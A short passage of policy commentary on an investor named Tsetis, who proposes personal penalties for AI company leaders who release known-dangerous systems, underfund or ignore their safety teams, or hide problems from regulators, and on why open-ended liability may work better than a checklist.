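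Tsetis, the investor in Anthropic and xAI, wants personal consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Most of the acts he lists can be discovered before a disaster, and an inspector could check budgets and warnings every year. "Underfund" would need a definition, since nearly every safety team could use more money.

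Tsetis also makes the best case against relying only on penalties for specific lapses. He concluded from running his supplement business that people learn what to test from a checklist, but worry about what it leaves out when they are personally exposed. An executive who can lose his post only for skipping a listed test may run just those tests, whereas one who can lose it for failing to take reasonable steps has to think about dangers that no regulator has written down.
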